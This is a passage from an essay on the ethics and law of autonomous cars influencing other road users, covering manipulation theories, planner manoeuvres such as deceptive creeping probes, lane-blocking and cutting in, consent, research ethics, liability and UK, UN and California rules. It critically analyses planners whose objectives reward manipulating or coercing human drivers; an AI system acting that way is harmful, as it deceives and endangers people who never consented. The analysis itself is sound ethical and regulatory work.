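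Crash rates also leave out the burdens a car places on other people without causing a crash. Suppose that once per mile a car makes somebody else brake and lose three seconds. Over 50 million miles, other people would lose nearly 42,000 hours, even if none of these delays involved a crash. A low crash rate could therefore result from people learning to avoid the car rather than from the car's ability to avoid them.

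Records of who was at fault have a similar gap, because they show who broke a rule but not who had to make an extra effort to prevent a collision. If a car merges and brakes, and the driver behind reacts too late, the police or insurers may blame that driver for following too closely. A crash two vehicles further back may never appear in the merging car's record.

The cars' own sensors could provide better evidence, since they track the speed of nearby vehicles. An operator could count how often the driver behind brakes hard after a merge, compare this with similar moments when the car stayed in its lane, and repeat the count after each software update. Outsiders cannot make this comparison from crash reports. Jacobs notes that companies must report their crashes but do not have to disclose how many miles their cars drive.

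## When it is permissible to influence another road user

Even if an operator published how often its cars make other drivers brake, someone would still have to decide whether they should be allowed to. Edging into a queue, waving a pedestrian across and boxing a driver in all change what another person does. Most people accept the first two but would object to being boxed in. Philosophers have studied the difference between acceptable and objectionable influence mainly in medicine, advertising and politics, and much of their vocabulary also applies to traffic.

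### Informing, nudging, deceiving, coercing and manipulating

To inform someone is to give them a true reason and leave the decision to them, as a car does when it flashes its hazard lights near a crash. A nudge is a subtle, non-coercive influence introduced to help people choose better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a cafeteria manager who puts healthier food at eye level. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) collects definitions of deception and coercion from the literature. To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not share. To coerce someone is to leave them no choice, or no acceptable one.

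Manipulation is harder to define. Philosophers usually place it between rational persuasion and coercion and give everyday examples such as nagging, guilt trips and false flattery, but they disagree about what these have in common.

Some say that manipulation bypasses reason, but taken literally this covers little besides hypnosis. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum therefore define manipulation as hidden influence, which the person does not notice and could not easily notice. An objection in the encyclopedia is that a teenager who nags for a phone can be manipulative without hiding anything.

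Others say that manipulation is trickery. In Robert Noggle's 1996 version, the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them, for example by causing a false belief or a misplaced fear. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account, but it has trouble with nagging, which need not trick anyone. A pressure account covers nagging because it counts as manipulation any attempt to get one's way by making it worse for the other person to refuse, short of coercion. However, most of its defenders claim only that some manipulation is pressure of this kind.

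Because these accounts disagree, an engineer who checks a planner against only one of them will approve manoeuvres that are wrong under another. A car that tailgates a driver until she moves over hides nothing and causes no false belief, so its behaviour is wrong only under the pressure account. A car that creeps forward when it does not plan to go puts little pressure on other road users, but it may well trick them.

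A planner also does not judge whether a person's belief is false. This makes it hard to apply Noggle's account of manipulation, which *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes as centred on the influencer and their intentions. One could conclude that machines never manipulate, or attribute the manipulation to their designers. Engineers can more easily apply Michael Klenk's definition, in which manipulating someone means influencing them without caring whether the method shows them a reason to do what the influencer wants. An engineer can check whether anything in the planner depends on the other driver understanding the situation correctly.

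A planner's response model limits the kinds of influence it can find. The 2016 planner assumes that the driver knows the car's plan, so it can't look for manoeuvres that work by misleading her. It can only change her situation, by taking up road or freeing it. This protects her only partly, because the car replans after every step and may then do something she did not foresee. A planner with a predictor learned from recorded traffic may lack even this limit. If people in the recordings wait when a car creeps forward, the planner could use creeping to hold them back, whether or not the car then goes.

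### The SHAPE framework

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues do not try to settle the definition. They presume that influence is acceptable unless it has some property that makes it wrong, and they group the candidate properties under five headings whose initials spell SHAPE:

- Secrecy, about either the intention or the means.
- Harm.
- Agency, which influence can reduce by removing options, attaching costs to them, bypassing reason, being hard to resist or going ahead without consent.
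- Privacy.
- Exogeneity, which means serving interests other than those of the person influenced, or giving one group power over another.

The list comes from a broad but unstructured search of the literature. Its compilers say that it is incomplete and that its headings overlap, and they assign no weights. Applied to driving, the list flags even an ordinary rush-hour merge, which disadvantages another driver, serves the merging driver and happens without consent. SHAPE is therefore good for finding objections to a manoeuvre but does not show whether they are serious.

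Privacy is a concern mainly when a car probes other drivers. A car that infers that a driver is distracted has information she did not choose to reveal. That seems harmless if the car discards the estimate seconds later, but much less so if the company stores it with her number plate.

### Four manoeuvres

The other objections depend largely on what the person can understand, refuse and gain, which differs a good deal among four manoeuvres from Sadigh's simulator.

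When the car backs up at the four-way stop, the driver correctly believes that the junction is clear and the car will wait. She can cross first or stay where she is, which delays her by a few seconds. Since she isn't deceived or pressed, there is little wrong with backing up on either the trickery account or the pressure account. One could still object that the planner chose the movement purely for its effect. The philosopher Claudia Mills says that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers" in this way. But the reason is a good one as long as the car waits until she is across. If engineers program the car to do so, backing up is about as close to informing her as a movement can get.

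Inching forward only to test a reaction is more troubling. A driver who sees a car creep into a junction will usually conclude that it intends to go. If the planner has already decided to wait, she is wrong and may brake unnecessarily. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often read intentions into robots that are physically present, although its evidence comes mostly from robots such as tutors and companions. The driver also can't opt out of the test, because braking and holding her speed both give the car information. She may benefit, though, because a car that detects that she is distracted can give her more room.

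This is deception only if somebody intends the driver's false belief. The information term rewards a revealing reaction whatever she believes, so the planner may not strictly be deceiving anyone. It still manipulates her by Klenk's definition, because it ignores whether she has a real reason to slow down. Engineers could remove most of the problem by letting the car inch forward only when it will go if she makes room. Human drivers usually mean this when they creep forward, so she would be right to interpret the car's movement that way.

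Moving a car only to test how people react also makes a shared signal less reliable. Suppose 90 of every 100 cars that creep forward at a junction then pull out. If another 100 cars creep forward only to test people, the share that pull out falls to 45%. Drivers may then stop reacting to creeping cars, including those that are about to pull out.

The car that blocks two lanes does not trick the driver behind it, who can see what it is doing, though probably not why. Her only alternative to taking the third lane is to stay behind the car, and in the simulation she gained nothing by moving. Fossa (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy*, describes three conditions that John Danaher proposed for judging how algorithms affect people's autonomy: people should be able to choose means to their ends rationally, have an adequate range of options, and be free from coercion and manipulation.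 Blocking the lanes does not impair the driver's reasoning, but it does reduce her options.

A case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, retold in the encyclopedia, shows why this is hard to classify. A man who wants a hospital bed pretends to be suicidal in front of a police officer, who takes him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. The man manipulated the officer's beliefs and the psychiatrist's situation. The blocked driver is like the psychiatrist, because the car changes the driver's situation without deceiving the driver. Mills would not call that manipulation, but a manoeuvre can be wrong even if it isn't manipulative. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right, so the useful question here is whether the car may occupy two lanes. It may have good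 reason to do so if it is shielding people at a crash, but a reward for pushing another driver to the left is a poor reason.

Cutting in to slow someone down can be pressure or coercion, depending on the distance. If a driver is travelling at 20 metres per second and the car pulls in 60 metres ahead at 15, she has 12 seconds to decide whether to brake or change lanes. If it pulls in 15 metres ahead, she has three seconds, and with no free lane beside her she has to brake. She sees the car but doesn't know that it is there to slow her, and she gains nothing unless there is a danger ahead. Braking is still the right response to a car in the way, but on Massimo Renzo's account that doesn't rule out manipulation, because manipulators exploit a person's ability to respond to reasons for their own ends rather than disabling it. However, he also requires them to make the person fall short of her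 reasons, and a driver who brakes to avoid a crash has not done so, which is why "coercion" fits better than "manipulation" when the gap is small.

A car might make another driver brake because it is cutting in to reach an exit, or purely because a term in its objective rewards the effect on her. Some philosophers would distinguish the two cases by the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The doctrine easily permits influence that is only a by-product. But a merge that works only if the driver behind brakes uses her braking as a means, so the doctrine treats it much like a case where the car sets out to influence her. This is too strict for a busy motorway, where a driver who refuses to rely on others may never get on. A rush-hour merge seems acceptable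 because other drivers expect it, can see the reason for it and make the same demand when they merge. None of these reasons applies when a car slows somebody purely because its objective rewards doing so.

### Why ask more of a car than of a human driver?

Human drivers routinely influence one another, so it can seem unfair to hold an autonomous vehicle to a stricter standard. A driver who brakes because a car cut in loses the same amount of time whether a person or a computer was driving that car. If a human driver may edge into a queue of traffic, a robotaxi should be allowed to as well.

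The fact that influence is unavoidable on a road doesn't justify all deliberate influence, though people sometimes argue that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this kind of argument with the example of a man on a crowded subway train, who can't avoid bumping into people but still may not shove a rival for the same job out of the doors. The example doesn't affect the comparison with the plumber, because shoving is wrong for everybody.

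Scale is a weaker objection to the comparison than central control, though critics raise it first. If each of Waymo's 1.53 million California rides in September 2026 had delayed one other driver by a second, the total would be 425 hours, and California's human drivers surely delay one another far more. The concern about central control is that one company decides how assertively a whole fleet drives, while millions of human drivers each decide for themselves. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues warn that small effects can add up to power over a population. Central control also has an advantage, since a company can correct bad driving behavior in every car with one update.

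Critics also object to optimisation against a model of the person. A human driver has only a rough sense of whom she can cut in front of, while a planner can estimate each driver's chance of yielding and choose accordingly. Suppose a car merges only when that chance exceeds 83.3%, as in the earlier example, and that cautious drivers yield 95% of the time and assertive ones 60%. A planner that can tell them apart will merge ahead of every cautious driver and no assertive one, so the cautious drivers bear all the delay. Rudinow counted playing on a supposed weakness as manipulation. The car's defenders can fairly answer that merging ahead of assertive drivers would be more dangerous. That justifies the choice of whom to merge ahead of, but the company could still make up for the delay by having its cars give way to cautious drivers more often elsewhere.

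Optimisation might also change what people want. Franklin and Ashton (2022), in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, argue that a robot that learns people's preferences will also alter them, and could make people more predictable to suit its objective. Their short paper is conceptual and concerns social robots. Driving experiments by Sagheb and colleagues give the argument mixed support, since most of the cars they tested lost influence as people learned.

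Commercial interest alone is a weaker objection. Taxi drivers and couriers also drive assertively to earn more, and few people would call every merge by a delivery van wrong for that reason. The profit motive matters more at scale, because a company that can save a few seconds on every ride by driving assertively has a steady reason to make all its cars slightly pushier.

The objection from reciprocity is stronger. A driver who cuts in must accept others doing the same, and she may feel embarrassed or raise a hand to apologise. An empty robotaxi has nobody on board to lose time or feel embarrassed. But a fleet can give way to others as often as it makes them wait, and unlike a human driver's manners, this is something its operator can count. If its cars make other people wait 1,000 times a day but wait for them only 200 times, the fleet is taking advantage of their courtesy.

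On balance, the comparison with the plumber holds for a single manoeuvre. A merge is as acceptable from an autonomous car as it would be from a human driver. The objections apply to the policy behind the manoeuvre. A company that decides how thousands of cars delay other road users should have to show how it distributes those delays, even though an individual driver does not.

### Whether a benefit justifies it

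Benefiting a person helps justify influencing her, but it isn't always enough. Nudges are meant to benefit the people they influence, and their ethics are still debated. Many philosophers hold that there is a presumption against manipulation. On one view, manipulation always counts against an act, though other considerations can outweigh it. On another, the presumption can disappear altogether, as it does when somebody bluffs in a game.

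The choice between these views affects what a car should do. Suppose there is debris in a lane and the driver behind the car should move over. The car could block her or flash its hazard lights, and either would help her. If manipulation and pressure always count against an act, the car should use the lights whenever they would work, but if the presumption against them disappears because she benefits, it doesn't matter which the car uses. The first view seems right here, since she also learns from the lights why she should move.

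The benefits to traffic may also go to people other than the driver who is influenced. The cars in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* sort the lanes by making human drivers lose patience. Reordering the mixed lane afterwards adds at most 9% to capacity on a two-lane road, and the same formula gives only 4% on a four-lane road. Each further manoeuvre therefore improves traffic less on a wide road, although it inconveniences the affected driver just as much.

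Separating autonomous cars from human drivers may not require pressure. A road authority could reserve a lane for autonomous cars and mark it with a sign, so drivers would know the rule and whom to complain to. If that clears human drivers from the lane about as well, it is hard to justify wearing down their patience instead.

### People as parts of a system

Suppose the driver who changes lanes loses no time because her new lane is just as fast. Some philosophers would say the car has still wronged her, because they follow Immanuel Kant in holding that one must never treat a person merely as a means. On this view, the planner used her impatience to carry out somebody else's plan, and she could reasonably resent that. The road-capacity paper's wording makes this objection easier to raise, since it describes cars that "actively design their environments", and those environments include people.

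The best argument for the other side comes from Sarah Buss, who points out that manipulation usually leaves the choice with the person, so it need not take away her autonomy, and that much of it is harmless or even valuable. Traffic engineers also treat drivers as a flow when they time the lights along a road, and few drivers feel insulted by this. Careful human drivers predict other people's movements too. So a vehicle does not wrong a person merely by representing her in an equation.

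A better test is whether the manoeuvre would still work if the driver knew its purpose. A run of green lights passes, and so does backing up at a junction, which works better the more clearly the driver understands it. A pure probe fails, because a driver wouldn't brake for a car that she knew was going to wait. But cutting in also passes, because a driver who knows its purpose still has to avoid a collision. The driver must therefore also have a real chance to refuse. The driver in the slow lane has some chance, because she can stay there, though the car is making that steadily less attractive. If she loses nothing, the wrong seems real but small, and a modest public benefit would outweigh it.

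### What it costs to leave people alone

Refusing to influence anyone also has drawbacks. A car that waits at the end of a slip road delays everybody behind it and may force them into riskier manoeuvres. Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess and identifies an opposite vice of failing to step in when one should, for instance by letting a drunk guest drive home. A car that detects a pedestrian walking towards a vehicle she cannot see, and does not warn her, would fail in the same way.

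*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control (2023)* notes that every proposed strategy for coordinating autonomous cars and people compromises some human value, such as safety, democracy or accountability. The most popular strategy is to make the cars drive more like people. A good argument for having them copy only lawful and decent habits is that a car that speeds because everybody else does adds to the danger. The same argument supports changing human driving, for example with devices that keep ordinary cars below the speed limit. Drivers would lose the physical ability to speed, but they never had the legal or moral freedom to put others at great risk.

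The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who worked with automotive engineers at Stanford, thinks everyday questions like these are harder than the famous ones about whom a car should kill in an unavoidable crash. Writing in The Conversation in 2018, he recalled his surprise that the engineers spent their meetings on how a car should approach a pedestrian crossing. He argues that such questions affect everyone in a city, so the city has to agree on how to balance people's interests. This is a strong reason not to let a fleet's owner decide how assertive its cars are. City-wide agreement works less well for individual manoeuvres, because no city could vote on each one a planner might find, and engineers still need some way to judge those nobody has discussed. A majority of drivers might also agree to a rule that leaves pedestrians waiting.

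### Questions for judging a manoeuvre

The following order puts safety first, because no convenience can make up for failing it.

1. Will everyone be safe if the person ignores the manoeuvre, misreads it, or does just what the car wants?
2. Would the car do the same thing if it had no effect on her? If so, ordinary traffic rules and courtesy are enough, and the remaining questions can be skipped.
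3. What will she probably believe about the car, and is it true?
4. Can she refuse, and what would refusing cost her?
5. Who gains and who pays, and do the same people keep paying?
6. Could the car or somebody else get the same result more openly, or with less pressure?
7. Would it still be acceptable if every car in the fleet did it daily and the public knew?

If the answer to the third question involves a false belief, the vehicle should not carry out the manoeuvre except in an emergency. The answers to the later questions have to be weighed together. For example, a driver who gains a lot can reasonably put up with some pressure.

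Suppose a woman is driving at 15 metres per second past a school where the speed limit is about 9 metres per second (20 miles per hour). A robotaxi ahead of her in the next lane is travelling at the limit. Its planner could move it in front of her purely to slow her down.

With a one-second response time and the braking limits used earlier (5 metres per second squared for her and 8 for the car in front), the safe distance is about 32 metres, so pulling in 25 metres ahead fails the first question. Pulling in 40 metres ahead passes, provided that the car can get out of the way if she is looking at her phone, because she would otherwise reach it in under seven seconds. She might also swerve around it, so the planner has to check that nobody is beside the road.

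The influence is clearly intentional, so the other questions apply. She will probably think the car needs her lane for a turn, which is false. She can refuse by overtaking if the neighbouring lane is free, perhaps going even faster than before, but otherwise she has no choice.

The answer to the fifth question is the strongest argument for the manoeuvre. The manoeuvre makes children safer without benefiting the company. The driver loses about 13 seconds over 300 metres, which she could have saved only by breaking the law.

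The answers to the last two questions give strong reasons against boxing in speeding drivers. By driving at the limit in its own lane, the car already holds back anyone behind it without misleading them, and the city can install a speed camera. A fleet that boxed in speeding drivers every day would be policing the roads without a police force's authority or accountability, relying on its own speed estimates and maps. If a map showed an old limit, every car using it would obstruct drivers who had done nothing wrong.

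The robotaxi should therefore not pull in front of her just because she is speeding. But if a child has already stepped into the road and the driver has not slowed, the robotaxi should first sound its horn and flash its lights. If she still does not react, it may pull in front of her, provided it leaves her enough room to stop, even though she will not understand why until she sees the child.

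## Consent, responsibility and the law

The speeding driver near the school never agreed to let a robotaxi change how she drives, and neither did anyone else on the road. If they had, most objections to probing them or slowing them down would be much weaker. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019), a study of consent between people and robots, cites lawyers' view that consent can make an act lawful that would otherwise be battery, as in a boxing match.

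### What a passing driver would have to agree to

Consent is valid only if a person knows what will happen, understands it and is free to refuse. She must also have the capacity to decide, and the law generally treats children and people who are drunk as lacking it. Sarathy and colleagues add that she can attach conditions or change her mind at any time.

A passing driver can hardly meet any of these requirements. At four words a second, she would need seven and a half seconds to read a 30-word notice about probing, and at 20 metres per second she would travel 150 metres while reading it. She also cannot opt out of a probe, and the car has no reliable way to tell whether she is sober.

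Better notices would not solve this. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that people can have the relevant information and still be unable to act on it. They cite an experiment in which a robot kept pressing people to continue a dull task. Nearly half obeyed, although the experimenters had told them they could stop at any time. Most of the evidence comes from robots with faces or voices, so it may not apply fully to cars. However, people also read intentions into the movements of a plain stick.

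Some road users consent through their conduct, as when a driver opens a gap and beckons a merging car. Sarathy and colleagues call this inferred consent. It covers only what the person had in mind. In their example, a diner who holds out his arms consents to the head waiter taking his coat, but not to a body search. Likewise, a driver who beckons a car in has not agreed to let it slow her down afterwards. People also refuse by gesture, as the family at the kerb did when they waved the driverless car on and it stopped anyway.

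The law sometimes excuses a person who reasonably but wrongly believed that somebody had consented. A confident response model does not by itself justify such a belief, because it predicts what a driver will do, which is different from what she is willing to accept. The model may give a 95% probability that she will brake when a car cuts in close, but she may brake only because she does not want to crash.

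Consent can also be presumed when a person would have agreed if there had been time to ask. Sarathy and colleagues give the examples of pushing a child out of the way of traffic and tapping a stranger on the shoulder to ask for directions. Outside emergencies, the contact generally has to be minor and customary. An ordinary rush-hour merge meets that condition, and pulling in front of a driver who has not seen a child counts as an emergency. Creeping forward with no intention of going is harder to defend, because drivers do not expect it.

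In rare cases the law overrides a person's refusal. For example, a police officer can keep a driver at the scene of an accident even if the driver demands to leave. A robotaxi company has no such authority over the drivers its cars might box in.

Much of what a car does to others needs no consent. Sarathy and colleagues describe two people sharing a library table, where each can move their books freely until the books cross the middle. Traffic rules on priority and safe distance set a similar boundary. A car that merges within those rules does not need the other driver's permission, but slowing her only to influence her needs more justification.

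### Tacit, hypothetical and public consent

People might tacitly consent to being influenced by autonomous vehicles just by using the road. John Locke made a similar argument in 1689, when he wrote that even somebody travelling freely on the highway tacitly consents to the government's laws. David Hume replied that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep does not consent to the captain's rule by staying, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Likewise, most people cannot give up using the roads without giving up work or school.

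The philosopher A. John Simmons holds that silence counts as consent only if the person knows that her consent is at issue and can object in time without suffering badly for it. A commuter who has never heard of probing doesn't know that her consent is at issue, so by this standard her silence is not consent to it. Her presence on the road could show at most that she accepts ordinary driving, including merges.

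Hypothetical consent does not require asking anyone. On T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Probably nobody could reasonably reject a rule that lets cars edge into dense traffic, because everyone needs to merge at some point. People who never ride in robotaxis could reasonably reject a rule that lets a fleet delay them to save its passengers time, unless the fleet gave way to them about as often. They would have less reason to reject a rule that allowed probing when it helped the people probed.

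Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all. Asking what rules road users would accept can still help a regulator choose fair rules, but a company cannot treat the answer as a driver's consent to be influenced.

A public authority can give actual permission on behalf of everyone. Britain opened applications for pilots of driverless taxis and buses in May 2026, and operators also need consent from local transport authorities such as Transport for London, according to the Department for Transport's *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026). California gives its cities less say. In August 2023, the state's Public Utilities Commission let Waymo and Cruise, then its competitor, expand paid rides in San Francisco over the objections of city officials.

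Permission from a public authority is the best of the substitutes for consent, because voters can remove the people who gave it and regulators can attach conditions to it. But an authority can approve only what it knows about, so a permit to carry passengers does not show that anyone agreed to an effect term if the application never mentioned one.

Officials could also ask the public directly. Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, surveyed more than 2,000 people about a self-driving city bus and held two workshops. They found broad support for protecting all road users equally and for forbidding the bus to take risks to save time or money. The second condition would rule out a merge that endangers someone if she fails to brake, but would allow a safe manoeuvre that only delays her. Workshop participants wanted the bus always to obey road rules, while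 survey respondents preferred it to break a rule if that would prevent an injury. A city would therefore have to ask about specific manoeuvres before claiming public support for them.

Notice is the weakest substitute for consent. Santoni de Sio (2016), in *Ethics and Self-driving Cars*, recommends special test zones like those in Fukuoka, Tsukuba and three other places in Japan, where signs and information warn people as they enter. Visitors can turn back, but residents have no such choice. Marking each vehicle has the same limitation, and people cannot learn from a label such as "automated" that the car might probe them. The label still helps people interpret what the car does, though some may take advantage of it by stepping out in front of the car.

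### Is probing research on human subjects?

A scientist normally needs drivers' consent and an ethics board's approval to test their reactions in a university simulator, but a company can test similar reactions on a public road without either.

The main US rules on research with people, known as the Common Rule, define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A person becomes a human subject if, for example, an investigator obtains information about her by intervening, which includes manipulating her surroundings for research purposes. A car that nudges towards a driver to see what she does, as human drivers also do, manipulates her surroundings. But if the planner uses her reaction only to choose its next move and then discards it, the manoeuvre is not designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge.

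Fleet comparisons look much more like research. Suppose a company assigns one of two merging styles at random, records how hard the driver behind brakes, and uses the results to predict how drivers in other cities will react. That is a systematic investigation, and its findings apply beyond the people the company tested.

There is a reasonable case against treating a comparison of two merging styles as research. Companies routinely compare versions of their products, and either style might be lawful on its own. Meyer and colleagues found in 2019 that people often object to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy without a test. Acting on that objection can leave people worse off. Suppose the driver behind brakes hard in two of every 1,000 merges under the old style and three under the new one. A comparison with 500,000 merges in each group causes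 500 extra cases of hard braking. If the company switched the whole fleet without a test, a million merges would cause 1,000 extra cases, and the company might never discover the increase.

However, the company chooses who bears the risk, profits from what it learns and exposes people who cannot opt out. Santoni de Sio compares learning by trial and error on public roads to selling a medicine before anyone has shown it to be safe. He wrote this in 2016, before robotaxis had driven tens of millions of miles, so it is now less persuasive as an objection to the cars in general. It still applies to a new manoeuvre that relies on people's reactions, because earlier mileage provides little evidence of how they will respond.

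Existing US rules mostly do not regulate these fleet comparisons. The Common Rule covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, so it usually doesn't apply to a company spending its own money. This gap became well known in 2014, when Facebook and Cornell researchers reported that they had altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to study their emotions. The journal that published the study later noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. A university that helps run a fleet comparison may have to submit its own part to an ethics board for review.

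Under the Common Rule, an institutional review board could waive consent if the study carried no more than minimal risk, would be impracticable without the waiver and did not harm people's rights or welfare. The researchers might have to inform people afterwards. A study comparing two ordinary merges could qualify. A study in which the car nudges towards drivers who may be looking at their phones probably could not, because Sadigh's simulated car sometimes hit such drivers.

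Independent review is a more realistic demand than consent. A research ethics board should review any comparison run across a fleet, whatever the law currently requires, though it need not review a single probe during an encounter. Reviewers could require the company to stop the comparison if hard braking reaches a set limit, and to publish the results.

### When somebody gets hurt

Suppose a robotaxi invites the pedestrian from the earlier example to cross, and a car in the next lane hits her. The other driver may be at fault, and the pedestrian may share the blame. Whether the robotaxi company also has to pay depends partly on whether it owed her any duty beyond keeping its own car from hitting her.

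American courts have faced a similar question about human drivers who wave others through. In *Sweet v. Ringwelski* (1961), a truck driver waved a child across a Michigan street and a car in another lane hit her. The state's supreme court held that a jury should decide whether the truck driver had been negligent. In *Peka v. Boose* (1988), the Michigan Court of Appeals declined to hold a driver liable for waving on another motorist, who still had to check the road for herself. The difference makes sense because a child is more likely to trust an adult's signal completely.

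Other cases have depended on whether the wave meant "I will wait for you" or "the road is clear". Only the second is a claim about other traffic. The Virginia Supreme Court found no liability in *Nolde Bros. v. Wray* (1980) but left the matter to a jury in *Ring v. Poelman* (1990). In *Gilmer v. Ellington* (2008), a California appeal court found that a driver who let another car turn left in front of him owed no duty to the motorcyclist with whom that car then collided. A court in California may therefore be reluctant to impose liability merely because a car gave way.

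The case for a duty is stronger for a robotaxi than for these drivers. A truck driver may be unable to see the next lane, but a robotaxi's sensors may have been tracking the approaching car for several seconds. If the robotaxi's reward function also gave credit for getting the pedestrian to cross, the company can hardly argue that the vehicle was only signalling that it would wait. The wording of a display also matters. Santoni de Sio suggests using lights to show a pedestrian that the car has detected her and will wait, which is a narrower message than "safe to cross", though a child may not notice the difference.

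Establishing that someone had a duty does not determine who pays for the harm. Santoni de Sio compares fault liability, which requires the victim to show that somebody was careless, with strict liability, which does not. Fault liability is fairer to careful engineers but may leave the victim with nothing if nobody could have foreseen how the planner would behave. Strict liability protects her but may discourage innovation. She also has no contract with the company, so its terms of service cannot settle who is liable.

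Britain has partly avoided this problem. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must first compensate the victim and can then seek to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The Act also covers accidents that the vehicle only partly caused, so it could apply to a robotaxi that never touched the pedestrian. Her lawyers would still have to show that the robotaxi's invitation helped cause the collision.

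### Records that would reveal the purpose

To establish whether a car's planner chose an action for its effect on someone, a court or regulator needs the reward function and its weights, the exact software version, and the sensor data from the moment of the decision. It also needs the main plans the planner considered, along with each plan's score and the reaction predicted for it.

Suppose the log shows that merging ahead of a driver scored 8 and merging behind her scored 6. Three of the 8 points came from a term that rewarded slowing her down. Without those points, merging ahead would score 5 and the car would merge behind her, so that term changed the decision. Rerunning the plan with a driver who does not react would show whether the car also relied on her braking.

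This test is harder to apply to a planner trained by trial and error, because the reward may have shaped its behavior during training but be absent from the software on the road. Investigators would also need the training objective, and the company's internal targets can be just as revealing. A team that measures success by how often other drivers give way is seeking influence, even if the code contains no explicit goal of influencing them.

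Companies and insurers have mostly been arguing about simpler records. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies access to data as one of the main unsettled issues in Britain, particularly data showing whether a person or the system was driving. This data helps decide which insurer pays but cannot show why a car merged.

A new EU directive on product liability could give victims more evidence about why an autonomous vehicle acted as it did. It treats software as a product, lets courts order companies to disclose relevant evidence, and requires courts to presume a defect if a company refuses. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury and property damage, so a driver who has only lost time cannot use it to get this evidence.

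### Britain's careful and competent driver

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government published a draft of these principles for consultation in June 2026 (*Automated vehicles*, 2026). The British Insurance Brokers' Association said the consultation would end on 9 September and expected the final version to reach Parliament in 2027 (BIBA, 2026). The main part of the Act was not yet in force in mid-2026, although the government had begun to allow pilots under a separate permit scheme.

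Three of the ten draft principles apply directly to influence. Vehicles should behave predictably, which includes communicating their intentions clearly. They should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group. They should also interact safely with everyone, which includes being considerate around people at greater risk.

On a natural reading, the requirement to communicate intentions counts against a car that creeps forward when it has decided to wait. The requirement to be predictable counts against the cars that Sagheb and colleagues made less predictable to preserve their influence. But a car that openly slows a driver from a safe distance is predictable and adds little risk. The word "considerate" might cover that driver, but the draft applies it mainly to vulnerable road users. Clinch and Chamberlayne explain in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that the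 law firm Stewarts thought the word too weak even for those users. The industry group techUK reports in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that it asked for the principles to be applied flexibly and in context.

Under the draft, vehicles should also follow the Highway Code, which contains more specific advice. Drivers should not wave or flash their lights to invite pedestrians on to a zebra crossing, because another vehicle may be approaching. They should never obstruct somebody who wants to overtake. Both rules apply to manoeuvres that a planner might produce, and driving without reasonable consideration for others is already an offence for humans.

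The Act would let officials investigate by demanding documents and questioning a company's staff. They could also suspend a vehicle's authorisation if it committed a traffic infraction. A company that gave false information relevant to safety, or withheld information it had to provide, would commit a crime. Individuals could face up to five years in prison, or 14 if a danger that the information would have revealed killed or seriously injured somebody.

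Information counts as relevant to safety if it would change a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. The fact that one merge in five works only if somebody brakes would probably qualify. The existence of a planning term that merely delays people might not, although a company that withheld it would still have to answer truthfully if officials formally asked about it. The government also chose to deal with explainability outside the principles, so the principles themselves do not require that anyone be able to inspect why a planner chose a particular action.

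### The UN regulation

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules were not yet binding in late 2026. The Secretary-General received the draft regulation on 28 July, and countries had six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Britain expects the regulation to take effect in early 2027.

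The regulation uses the same standard of a competent and careful human driver and requires manufacturers to present a structured safety case. It also provides for monitoring vehicles in service and storing data from the driving system, according to ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*. That data can reveal a planner's purpose only if it includes the plans the car rejected.

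The provision most relevant to influence concerns unreasonable disruption of traffic. A working group's proposed guidance on it, listed by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, would allow normal interaction that makes others react. Cars could then merge in the ordinary way and would not have to freeze to avoid affecting other drivers. The guidance was still a draft in 2026, and "normal" could refer either to how hard another driver has to brake or to the purpose of the maneuver that made her brake.

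An older UN rule, Regulation No. 79, sets a numerical limit on the first of these for driver-assistance systems that change lanes. Such a system must not start a lane change if a driver approaching from behind would have to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared to keep a one-second gap. The rule assumes that she starts braking after 0.4 seconds. If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and she is travelling at 25, she must be at least 26 metres back. This limits how strongly the car can affect her, whatever its purpose. Regulators could set a similar limit for driverless cars, though with a longer reaction time.

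### California

The United States has not joined the agreement behind the UN regulation, so cars in California are subject to state traffic law and federal vehicle standards. California's Vehicle Code forbids drivers to change lanes or reverse until they can do so with reasonable safety. It also forbids them to drive so slowly that they block normal traffic, unless they have a safety reason. A car could break the first rule by reversing towards a cyclist at a four-way stop, and the second by crawling to wear down the driver behind.

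Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer of a driverless car. The notice concerns what the car did on the road, so an officer has no reason to ask whether the planner chose the maneuver to influence other road users. Police have no grounds for a notice if the car obeyed traffic rules.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

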